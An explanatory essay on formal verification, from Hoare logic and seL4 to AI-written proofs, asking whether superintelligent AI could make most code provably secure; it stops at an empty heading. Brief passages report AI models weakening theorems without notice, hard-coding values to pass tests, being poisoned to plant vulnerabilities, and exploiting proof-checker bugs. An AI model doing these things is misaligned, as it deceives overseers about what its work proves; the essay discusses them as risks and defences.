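# Formally verified software and whether superintelligent AI could make most of the world's code provably secure

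## What it means to prove a program secure

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A machine checks the proof. The method dates from the 1960s, but for most of the time since then it remained work for specialists, because the proofs took far more expert labour than the programs themselves. Its best-known successes, such as the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, are small compared with the software that most people use. In 2026 AI systems began to write such proofs for widely used code. This raises the question of whether AI much better than the best human experts at proof and programming could make most of the world's software provably secure.

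### Tests and proofs

Programmers mostly gain confidence in software by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will multiply almost none of those pairs in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every product to be right.

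Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the exception: running a function on every possible input amounts to a proof if the set of inputs is finite. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a laptop can often work through in minutes. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, too many for any computer to finish. A fuzz test, which feeds a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash, checks a larger sample of the possible inputs but not all of them.

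The more components a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole program is correct at roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, that is about one chance in 23,000.

A proof works from the text of the program. It assumes only that the input meets a stated condition and follows what each instruction does to that input, so the conclusion covers every input that meets the condition. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when Q finishes. Textbooks now usually write {P} Q {R} and call it a Hoare triple. P is the precondition, R is the postcondition, and together they make up the specification.

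Each kind of instruction has its own rule. For an assignment such as x := x + 1, anything that should be true of x afterwards must be true of x + 1 beforehand, so the program must start with x ≥ 0 to end with x ≥ 1. Loops are harder because the number of passes depends on the input, so nobody can check them one at a time. Hoare's rule for loops requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. If someone can find an invariant, it will still be true when the loop stops, regardless of the number of passes.

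### Binary search, line by line

Binary search looks up a value x in a sorted list a of n numbers. It inspects the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain x, and repeats.

```
lo = 0;  hi = n - 1;
while (lo <= hi) {
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
    if (a[mid] < x)       lo = mid + 1;
    else if (a[mid] > x)  hi = mid - 1;
    else                  return mid;
}
return -1;
```

The precondition is that a holds n numbers in ascending order. The postcondition is that the program returns an index at which x occurs, or −1 if x is not in the list. If the list is unsorted, the triple does not guarantee anything about what the program does.

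The invariant has two parts. First, the bounds stay inside the list, so lo ≥ 0 and hi ≤ n − 1. Second, if x occurs at some index k, then lo ≤ k ≤ hi, which means x can only be in the part of the list still being searched.

Before the first pass, the stretch is the whole list, so both parts hold trivially. Now suppose they hold at the start of some pass, with lo ≤ hi. The midpoint is the average of lo and hi, rounded down, so it lies between them and is a valid index. If a[mid] is smaller than x, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. Any occurrence of x must therefore be at mid + 1 or later, so moving lo there keeps the invariant true. If a[mid] is larger than x, any occurrence must be at mid − 1 or earlier by the same reasoning, so hi can move there. If a[mid] equals x, the program returns mid, as the postcondition requires. If the program never finds x, the loop ends when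 lo is greater than hi. No indices are then left to search, so by the invariant x is not in the list, and −1 is the right answer.

Hoare's triple describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a program that runs forever satisfies any postcondition. To prove that a loop terminates, we can use a variant, a whole number that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink indefinitely. In this search, hi − lo is a variant because each pass that does not return lowers it by at least one, and the loop stops once it falls below zero. Bertrand Meyer, who analyzes a similar search in Communications of the ACM, notes that the logarithm of the stretch's length is also a variant, and using it to prove termination also proves that the search is fast.

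### Where the proof breaks

The program above has a bug. Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the same bug was in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bloch had also put the bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The fault is in the sum lo + hi. A standard Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A sum just past that limit wraps around to a negative number. Suppose a list has 1.5 billion elements and x is in the upper half. The first pass sets lo to 750,000,000 and leaves hi at 1,499,999,999. On the second pass their sum is 2,249,999,999, which the machine stores as −2,044,967,297, so the midpoint becomes −1,022,483,648. The proof fails at the step that looked safest, where it assumes that the average of two numbers lies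 between them. This is true of mathematical integers but not always of the machine's, because their sum can overflow.

Hoare anticipated this problem in his 1969 paper, which lists three things a computer might do on overflow (never complete the operation, stick at the maximum, or wrap round) and asks that any proof relying on one of them state it as a precondition. Modern tools do this routinely. In *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, Marché and Filliâtre give the faulty version to a verifier that models machine integers. The verifier cannot prove that the sum stays in range, and the failed proof identifies the faulty line. The repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo) / 2, which never exceeds hi. Bloch's first fix for C was itself faulty because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and it stood until a reader pointed this out in 2008.

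Bloch concluded that a program must be tested as well as proved correct. That is fair advice, but tests had also missed the bug, as had nine years of daily use. The case better supports a narrower conclusion. Every proof about software needs a machine model, a mathematical description of how the processor and operating system behave, and the proof holds only as far as that description is accurate. Bentley's argument was sound for a machine with unlimited integers, but the program ran on one with limited integers.

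### Two families of tools

Nobody proves large programs on paper. The tools fall into two families, which divide the labour differently.

An automated verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, takes code annotated with its specification and invariants, works out the logical conditions that must hold, and passes them to an automatic solver. *Example*, from the guide to the Rust verifier Verus, shows this with binary search. The programmer writes eight short conditions and the solver completes the proof. The automation is brittle, however. If the programmer instead defines "sorted" as each element being at most the next, which is equivalent, the solver loops until it reaches its resource limit.

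*DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (2017) explains that Dafny can often prove termination unaided, but that developers normally have to supply invariants for loops. According to *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), invariants are harder to write than pre- and postconditions because they depend on how the particular code works. For example, all search methods have the same postcondition, but different search algorithms need different invariants.

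In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the author writes the proof, usually with the help of small programs that search for the next steps. This takes more work but can express almost any mathematics. However the proof was produced, a small proof checker, often called the kernel, checks the complete formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

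The kernel is the important part for AI's prospects because it checks proofs mechanically. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but once the kernel accepts it, it does not matter who found it. The computer scientist Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proof an unusually good job for language models, because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People who read ordinary AI-written code have no such checker to filter out nonsense.

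The proof checker can contain mistakes. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean's own language, on the principle that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone. One bug, fixed in Lean in July 2026, let a malicious program prove any statement.

A proof can also be valid and establish the wrong thing. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an account of writing compiler proofs with AI agents, warns that the models sometimes weaken a theorem without notice to make it easier to prove. If a few words were dropped from the binary search postcondition, so that −1 no longer implied that x is absent, a program that always returns −1 would pass. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A separate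 tool then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to show that the program is secure: the specification, the machine model, the checker and the hardware. Its size varies with the tool. The Verus guide rules out verifying either Verus itself or the Rust compiler, so users have to trust both. Users can also tell Verus to assume a fact without proof, but the program's correctness then depends on that assumption too, according to Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*. The seL4 proofs have a much smaller trusted base, though seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still includes hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the machine.

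### From crashes to secrets

Calling a program verified means little without saying which property was proved. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* defines five levels of verification. At stone, the code follows the rules of the SPARK language. Bronze adds that no variable is used before it has a value. Silver rules out run-time errors, gold proves a few key properties of the particular system, and platinum proves that the program meets its full requirements. For security, it helps to divide the levels slightly differently, by how much must be specified.

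The most basic guarantee is that a program won't crash, for example by dividing by zero or indexing past the end of a list. These requirements are the same for every program, and a tool can generate them without anyone writing a specification.

Memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, is equally generic and matters more to an attacker. Bloch's bug shows the difference between the two properties. Java checks every index, so the negative midpoint only crashes the program. C does not check, so the program may read whatever is at that address and keep running. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, so even a generic proof could rule out many vulnerabilities.

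Functional correctness means that the program computes exactly what its specification says. Proving it requires someone to write down what that particular program should do. This took one sentence for binary search, but a web browser would need a very long document, and people would disagree about what belongs in it.

Secrecy is even harder, because it concerns what an observer can learn. A password check that compares letters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch is functionally correct, since it gives the right answer for every input. But an attacker who times the replies can work out how many letters were right and guess the password one letter at a time. A proof of secrecy has to define what the attacker can see and show that the secret doesn't affect it. For a messaging protocol, the specification must also list which keys the attacker may have stolen and when.

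### What no algorithm can decide

Readers who know some computer science may object that proving a program secure is impossible in principle, because Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applied it to its own text and then did the opposite, halting if the answer was "runs forever" and looping if the answer was "halts". The algorithm would therefore be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

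In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. His proof shows that a tool that could decide such a property for every program could also solve the halting problem. For example, suppose a tool could tell whether any given program computes the square of its input. To learn whether program A halts on input i, we could give the tool a new program that runs A on i, discards the result, and then squares its own input. The new program computes squares exactly when A halts on i, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

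Rice's theorem implies that no system running on a computer, however intelligent, can correctly decide for every program and every specification whether the program meets the specification. Particular programs can still be proved correct, as binary search was above, and checking whether a given text is a valid proof is a routine computation.

Engineers can also work around the theorem because they choose which programs to write. A program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture by trying one number after another runs forever if the conjecture is true, so proving that it never halts means proving the conjecture. If an engineer adds a counter that stops the program after a billion attempts, it is trivial to prove that it halts. A company could ship only code that comes with a proof. It would reject a few correct programs, but it would never need a procedure that works for every program.

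If a proof exists, a computer could in theory find it by brute force, running all possible texts through the checker in order of length until the checker accepts one. This might take longer than the universe will last, so the practical obstacle is searching skillfully enough to find a proof in a reasonable time.

### What the question asks

A superintelligent AI here means one far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including proof and programming. It could search for proofs skillfully and at scale, finding invariants and long chains of lemmas. It could also draft specifications and rewrite existing code that was hard to verify into a form that was easier. It would still be bound by Rice's theorem, and it would not automatically know what a program's owners want from the program. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will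 shift to making sure the properties proved are the ones people care about.

Proving a program secure means proving that it has stated security properties against stated attackers in a stated machine model. The attackers must be specified because a password check can be provably secure against someone who sees only "yes" or "no", but insecure against someone who can also time the response.

"Most code" is the least precise part of the question, and there are at least three ways to measure it, the most obvious being lines written. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the Linux kernel at about 40 million lines and the Chrome browser at about 50 million. Cook's *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* cites a survey of 32 verified systems in actual use, the largest of which had hundreds of thousands of lines. By this measure, very little of the world's code has been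 verified, and the total amount of code keeps growing as AI writes more software.

One could instead count every copy of the machine code in use. The file-transfer library libcurl has 149,000 lines and is in billions of devices. The database SQLite has 156,000 lines and is in smartphones and web browsers. Together they are about a third of one percent as long as Linux and Chrome combined. Under this count, each proof must also cover more, because devices run the compiler's output, and a proof about the source code applies to that output only if the compiler is correct.

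The most relevant way to count the world's code for security is to count code exposed to attackers, meaning code that handles data from strangers. This code is also the hardest to count, because exposure depends on how people connect programs. A program that reads only its owner's files becomes exposed when someone connects it to an email inbox. Whether AI could make most code provably secure can depend on how the code is counted. An AI that proved only the most widely copied libraries secure could cover a large share of the code running in the world and still leave nearly all the lines ever written without a proof.

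## What experts proved by hand and what it cost

The best-documented proof from the years before AI is of the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can undo every protection above it. seL4's designers kept it tiny by moving file systems, networking and device drivers into ordinary programs. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines.

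### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines states what each system call does. An executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype written in Haskell, defines the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C code itself. The team proved that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and then that the C code does only what the executable one allows. Klein (2009) gives about 110,000 lines of proof for the first step and 55,000 for the second. Libraries and generated proofs bring the total to 200,000.

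Most of the effort in the first step went into invariants. The whole proof has more than 150 of them, and many describe the entire kernel, unlike the invariant for binary search. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still points to an object inside the block. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the code checks only whether the access right to that block has any "children" in a tree of access rights. To justify this shortcut, the team proved that every object in use has an access right somewhere, and that any right to an object inside the block descends from the block's own right. So if the block's right has no children, nothing inside the block is in use. Every system call must keep these facts true.

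Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that designing and coding the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Of those 20 person-years, 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification that requires much weaker evidence.

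Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before that stage of the proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### From correctness to security

A kernel that matches its specification is secure only if the specification is secure. The team therefore went on to prove integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn data without permission. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months. Integrity can be written as a Hoare triple about the abstract specification, and the existing proof guarantees that any such triple proved about the specification also holds for the C code.

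Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, because the existing proof does not extend it from the specification to the code in the same way. If the specification allows two outcomes and the code picks one based on a secret, the code meets the specification but still leaks the secret. The team spent 18.5 person-months making the specification allow only one outcome in each case and repairing the older proofs to match. They spent another 1.8 changing the scheduler, whose choice of what to run next could carry information between programs. The confidentiality proof itself took 20.4.

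Later changes to the kernel took more work to verify when they affected more invariants. A small local optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding a new kind of access right for replies to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke so many invariants that the repairs took about a person-year. By 2026, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the kernel had grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines and the proofs to well over a million.

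### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

Each combination of processor and features needs its own proof. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, finished the first functional correctness proof for the version of seL4 that limits each task's processor time. That proof applies to RISC-V processors. In August, the company completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. For 64-bit Intel processors, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but neither security property. No listed configuration covers start-up or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single processor core, though work on a version with a separate copy of the kernel on each core is under way.

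The seL4 project maintains both verified and unverified code, so their defect records can be compared. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but it also reports defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program crash the kernel on Intel machines with virtualization turned on. After the August 2026 proof, version 17.0.0 fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of them. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the unverified parts include multicore and virtualization code, which is probably harder to get right.

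### CompCert and the Csmith study

Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source does.

Estimates of the effort behind Leroy's verified compiler differ. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, the same figures as Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives 6 person-years, probably because the compiler kept growing. In Leroy's breakdown, 14% of the lines are the compiler, 10% define the meaning of the languages involved and 76% are proof, or about five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

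A post by the developers of Dafny puts the ratio at eight. Cadar and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AI for Program Verification*, also give eight, citing a 2006 paper by Leroy, but they describe those lines as specification when most of them are proof. The difference matters for AI because people have to read a specification and agree with it, while a machine can check the proof.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert alongside unverified compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs whose meaning the C standard fully determines. They compiled each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimization settings, and ran the results. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source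 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had bugs too. The testers found six mistranslations in its front end, the stage that reads the C source, which had no proof at the time. In one case, CompCert treated a comparison between −1 and the result of a logical test as unsigned, which reversed the answer. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover such type conversions. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore emit an instruction that did not exist, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected.

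About six CPU-years of testing found no mistranslations in CompCert's verified optimization stages, whereas the testers had found bugs in the same stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert attempts fewer aggressive optimizations than GCC or LLVM, which explains some of the difference, and its output can be slower. The result is still strong evidence that the proof worked, because the bugs found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

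### Cryptography in browsers

Verified cryptography reached far more users than seL4 or CompCert. HACL* is a library of encryption routines written in F*, a language that sends most proof conditions to an automatic solver. A tool then translates the routines into C. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan, Protzenko and Beurdouche introduced the library in a 2017 paper that reports proofs of memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence. Secret independence means that no branch or memory address depends on a secret, which rules out the kind of timing leak in the letter-by-letter password check. Mozilla began shipping HACL* code in Firefox the same year.

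The library was written in about 23,000 lines of F*, including proofs, which produced about 7,200 lines of C. Ciphers and hash functions needed roughly two lines of proof per line of code, and each took about one person-week. Routines for arithmetic on very large numbers needed up to six, and the three main ones took several person-months.

In *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues used Rocq to verify Fiat-Crypto, a program that generates arithmetic code for cryptography. Given a prime number, Fiat-Crypto produces fast code for calculating with remainders modulo that prime, and the same proof covers all the code it produces. The team ran it on about 80 primes, and Google uses its output in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome. Each new prime adds code but no new proof, so a ratio of proof to code means little here. The proof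 covers only the arithmetic, and the rest of BoringSSL relies on other kinds of checking.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Much of what large companies call formal verification concerns designs. An engineer writes a short model of a system, and a tool called a model checker explores every state the model can reach, usually for a small number of machines. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how this method found a data-loss bug in the database DynamoDB that took at least 35 steps to appear and that design reviews and testing had missed. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that Amazon's teams still work this way, including on the storage service S3. Model checking can find deep flaws in a design, but programmers can still make mistakes when they turn the design into code.

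Microsoft has tried to narrow that gap. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard and colleagues (2025) checked a model of the software behind one of Microsoft's cloud ledgers, then tested whether recorded runs of the real C++ program matched the model. They found six subtle bugs. This method takes much less work than a proof about the code, but it doesn't cover runs that nobody recorded.

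Both companies also run formally verified code. Amazon spent four years rewriting the engine that decides whether each request to its cloud is allowed. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) reports that the new engine, written in Dafny, handles a billion calls per second and runs three times as fast as the old one. Amazon's cryptographic library includes assembly routines with proofs about their machine code. In December 2025 the company announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small verified component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its newest Arm servers.

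Microsoft uses verified code to check the format of incoming network data in Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in its cloud. In 2025 the company described a project to rewrite parts of its main cryptographic library in Rust and prove them correct in Lean. Expert labour was easiest to justify for small components like these, where a mistake could do unusually serious damage.

### A baseline for AI

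| Proof | Lines of code | Lines of proof per line of code | Person-years per thousand lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| seL4, functional correctness | 8,700 | 23 | 1.3, or 2.4 with tools |
| seL4, integrity and confidentiality | 8,700 | not counted separately | 0.5 more |
| CompCert (2009) | 5,900 | 5 | 0.5 |
| HACL*, ciphers and hash functions | about 300 each | 2 | 0.07 |
| HACL*, large-number arithmetic | not counted separately | up to 6 | several person-months in all |

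These figures are rough, and the projects counted differently. The seL4 total includes libraries, while CompCert's lines of code are in Rocq's compact language and would be longer in C. Even so, the kernel took more than 30 times as much work per line as the hash function. A hash function does one calculation and stops, whereas almost every function in a kernel can change data that the others rely on. An AI that proves a thousand lines of code in a day would save a few weeks of expert work if the code is cryptographic, and more than a year if it comes from a kernel.

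Experts verified only a tiny share of the world's software by hand. seL4, the 2009 version of CompCert and the first release of HACL* add up to about 22,000 lines, or one line for every 1,800 in the Linux kernel. Even if each of the 32 systems in the survey that Cook cites had a million lines, which is more than the largest of them has, together they would be shorter than the Linux kernel. Micro Focus estimated in 2022 that businesses were running about 800 billion lines of code in the old language COBOL alone. At a million lines each, the 32 systems would amount to one line for every 25,000 of COBOL, or one for every 2,500 if the estimate were ten times too high. The verified share is larger if every copy in use is counted, since Firefox and Chrome run verified arithmetic on billions of devices, but that arithmetic makes up only a few thousand lines of Chrome.

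## The case that AI could prove most of the world's code

Experts verified so little software by hand partly because there were so few of them. Kleppmann's guess is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. Optimists think AI can end this shortage, and their case has five premises:

1. Finding the proof is the most expensive part of verifying a program.
2. A proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.
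3. AI gets better at finding proofs quickly, because a checker can grade its attempts during training.
4. People can reuse proved components, which spreads the cost of each proof over many users.
5. A proved property holds against every attacker that the specification and machine model cover, however intelligent.

They conclude that sufficiently capable AI could make most of the world's code provably secure.

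All five premises appear in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They mainly wanted to control AI itself, by making powerful computers run a program only after checking the safety proof that came with it. Later writers mostly defend parts of the case, with better evidence than anyone had in 2023.

### Finding the proof

Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would remove them. At seL4's rate of half a working day per line, one expert would need about 23 years to verify a 10,000-line program. The program's owner would pay for that only if they expected the bugs to cost more than 23 years of the expert's salary. If AI made the proof a thousand times cheaper, the bugs would only have to cost more than about a week's salary.

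Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, trying every combination could take 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about a trillion. If the AI first guesses a statement that lies halfway through the proof, it can search for two 20-step proofs instead, which takes at most about two million attempts.

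This works only if the halfway statement is true and useful. In program proofs such statements are often invariants, like the one for binary search or the 150 in seL4, and finding them took much of the experts' effort. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the coding agent Claude Code can now infer most of the invariants for simpler distributed protocols within minutes.

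The best evidence on proof search comes from mathematics. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating it into computer-checkable form would take years. In August 2026 the AI model Claude finished the translation in 11 days, according to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The translation is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Lean's main mathematical library. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote none of the mathematics.

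Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three more weeks for a major theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. That evening, they finished the part they needed.

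Claude had a published proof to follow, so the project is evidence of AI's ability to fill in steps more than its ability to have new ideas. AI can also find new proofs. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, with proofs that others could check independently. But verifying software may mostly require filling in steps. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that good programmers always have an argument for why their code works, which an AI could expand into a formal proof. This helps less with old code whose programmers have left, or with code that never had a good argument behind it.

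AI provers have improved quickly. Tegmark and Omohundro cite systems that proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. One reason to expect further progress is that a model in training can attempt a proof, run the checker and learn from the attempts that pass, without a person grading any of them. De Moura adds that a proof assistant shows what remains to be proved after each step, whereas an automatic solver that returns only pass or fail gives the model little to learn from. The verification company Theorem reports in *lf-lean* that AI's ability to verify software is improving faster than expected and seems to be catching up with its ability to write unverified software.

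### Trusting the checker instead of the AI

De Moura worries most about AI-written code that nobody reviews. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could build Linux, but it contained values hard-coded to pass its tests. Hard-coding values would not get a program past a proof, because a proof covers every input. De Moura also warns that someone who tampered with a model's training data could make the model plant vulnerabilities too subtle for reviewers to notice.

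If a checker verifies the AI's proof, people don't need to know whether the AI was careless or malicious. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. The checker can be tiny, and one for Metamath is 300 lines of Python. The British research agency ARIA based a 2026 funding call on the same idea. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

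This premise could become harder to satisfy as AI improves, because a better prover is also better at finding flaws in the checker. Training that rewards accepted proofs would reward an exploit just as much as a real proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) has already used a bug in Lean to make a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked.

The best protection is to use several independent checkers. Claude's much longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed two checkers besides Lean's own. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of the checkers for Lean proofs had themselves been verified and that a third soon would be.

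### Sharing proved components

De Moura calls each verified component "a permanent public good". A proof that the database SQLite is correct would cover every phone and browser that uses the proved version. He also expects proved components to fit together better than tested ones. Two components can each pass their tests and still fail when combined, because one makes an assumption that the other violates. If both are proved to meet a shared specification of how they interact, the proofs rule this out.

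His example of what AI can already do is Claude's rewrite of zlib, a compression library used in a vast number of programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer who works on Lean, had Claude write the Lean version with little guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The first version of the theorem covered only data smaller than one gigabyte, a limit Claude chose because it was enough to make the proof work. In the version that the Lean project presented in June 2026, the caller can choose the limit.

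For security, that theorem is weaker than it sounds because it covers only data that the library's own compressor produced, while an attacker would send malformed data. It would also be true of a compressor that left the data unchanged, so the evidence that Claude's version handles the real zlib format comes from the tests it passed. Programs that use the original C library gain nothing until their owners switch.

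Sharing proofs is harder still across different tools. In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the formal verification company Galois counts dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of C and of related matters such as how memory behaves. It says proofs rarely carry over from one set of tools to another, so a proved library may be of little use to someone trying to prove a program that calls it. Galois wants each major language to have one shared definition and thinks AI could greatly speed up the work. AI could also translate proofs between definitions, but people would still have to agree on which definition to use.

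### Attackers who are more intelligent than the defenders

Another Galois essay, *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, argues that finding and fixing bugs is a losing strategy. Mozilla used AI to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar AI, and they need only one bug the defenders missed. If a program has 400 bugs and the defenders have a 99% chance of catching each one, their chance of catching all of them is about 2%. A proof that rules out a whole class of bugs doesn't depend on finding them one by one.

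A proof's guarantee also doesn't depend on who the attacker is. Tegmark and Omohundro's central point is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. If no possible input can corrupt a program's memory, even a superintelligent attacker can't find one that does. The attacker could still exploit anything that the specification or machine model leaves out, such as the timing of replies.

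They go further and argue that proof is the only safe option. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated in a way that a powerful AI might find.

In principle, if a finite machine can never reach an unsafe state, a list of all the states it can reach would prove it. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the list could be far too long to write down. A secure program might have no proof short enough to be practical. An insecure program might also have a flaw that no attacker could find in the lifetime of the universe. In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro gives a practical answer, which is to design systems so that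 their safety can be verified. The optimists' case is therefore partly about replacing the world's existing code, as well as proving it.

### How programs differ from theorems

Proofs about programs tend to be longer but less deep than proofs in mathematics. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The 180 million lines average about 1.5 million per library, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is as long as the proofs for about nine libraries. Many steps in a program proof only show that an index is in range or that a sum does not overflow. AI has its greatest advantage over people in this kind of work because it never gets bored.

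Other differences make programs harder to verify. Mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but the claim that a program is secure is often false until someone fixes the program. An AI that fails to find a proof must work out whether to keep searching or to look for a bug. Mathematicians also agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, and the Lean proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof about a C program relies on a definition of C and on models of everything else that affects the result. Galois's *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists operating systems, concurrency and ambiguous specifications among the difficulties. Finally, unlike theorems, programs keep changing after someone verifies them.

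In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving pointed to compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips as targets for AI-driven verification. These targets differ in difficulty. Experts verified the CompCert compiler without AI, and what a compiler should do is fairly clear. Linux is thousands of times longer than seL4, and its developers never designed it to be verified. In *High Voltage*, Galois describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux, or about 0.003% of the kernel, that set up connections for the private-network software WireGuard.

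Work on chips has begun too. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic is applying its AI prover to hardware as well as software. Another company, SF-Tensor, is using Lean to define the language that programs for NVIDIA's graphics chips compile to. That would allow proofs about programs that run on the chips, but not about the chips themselves.

### What greater intelligence would and would not solve

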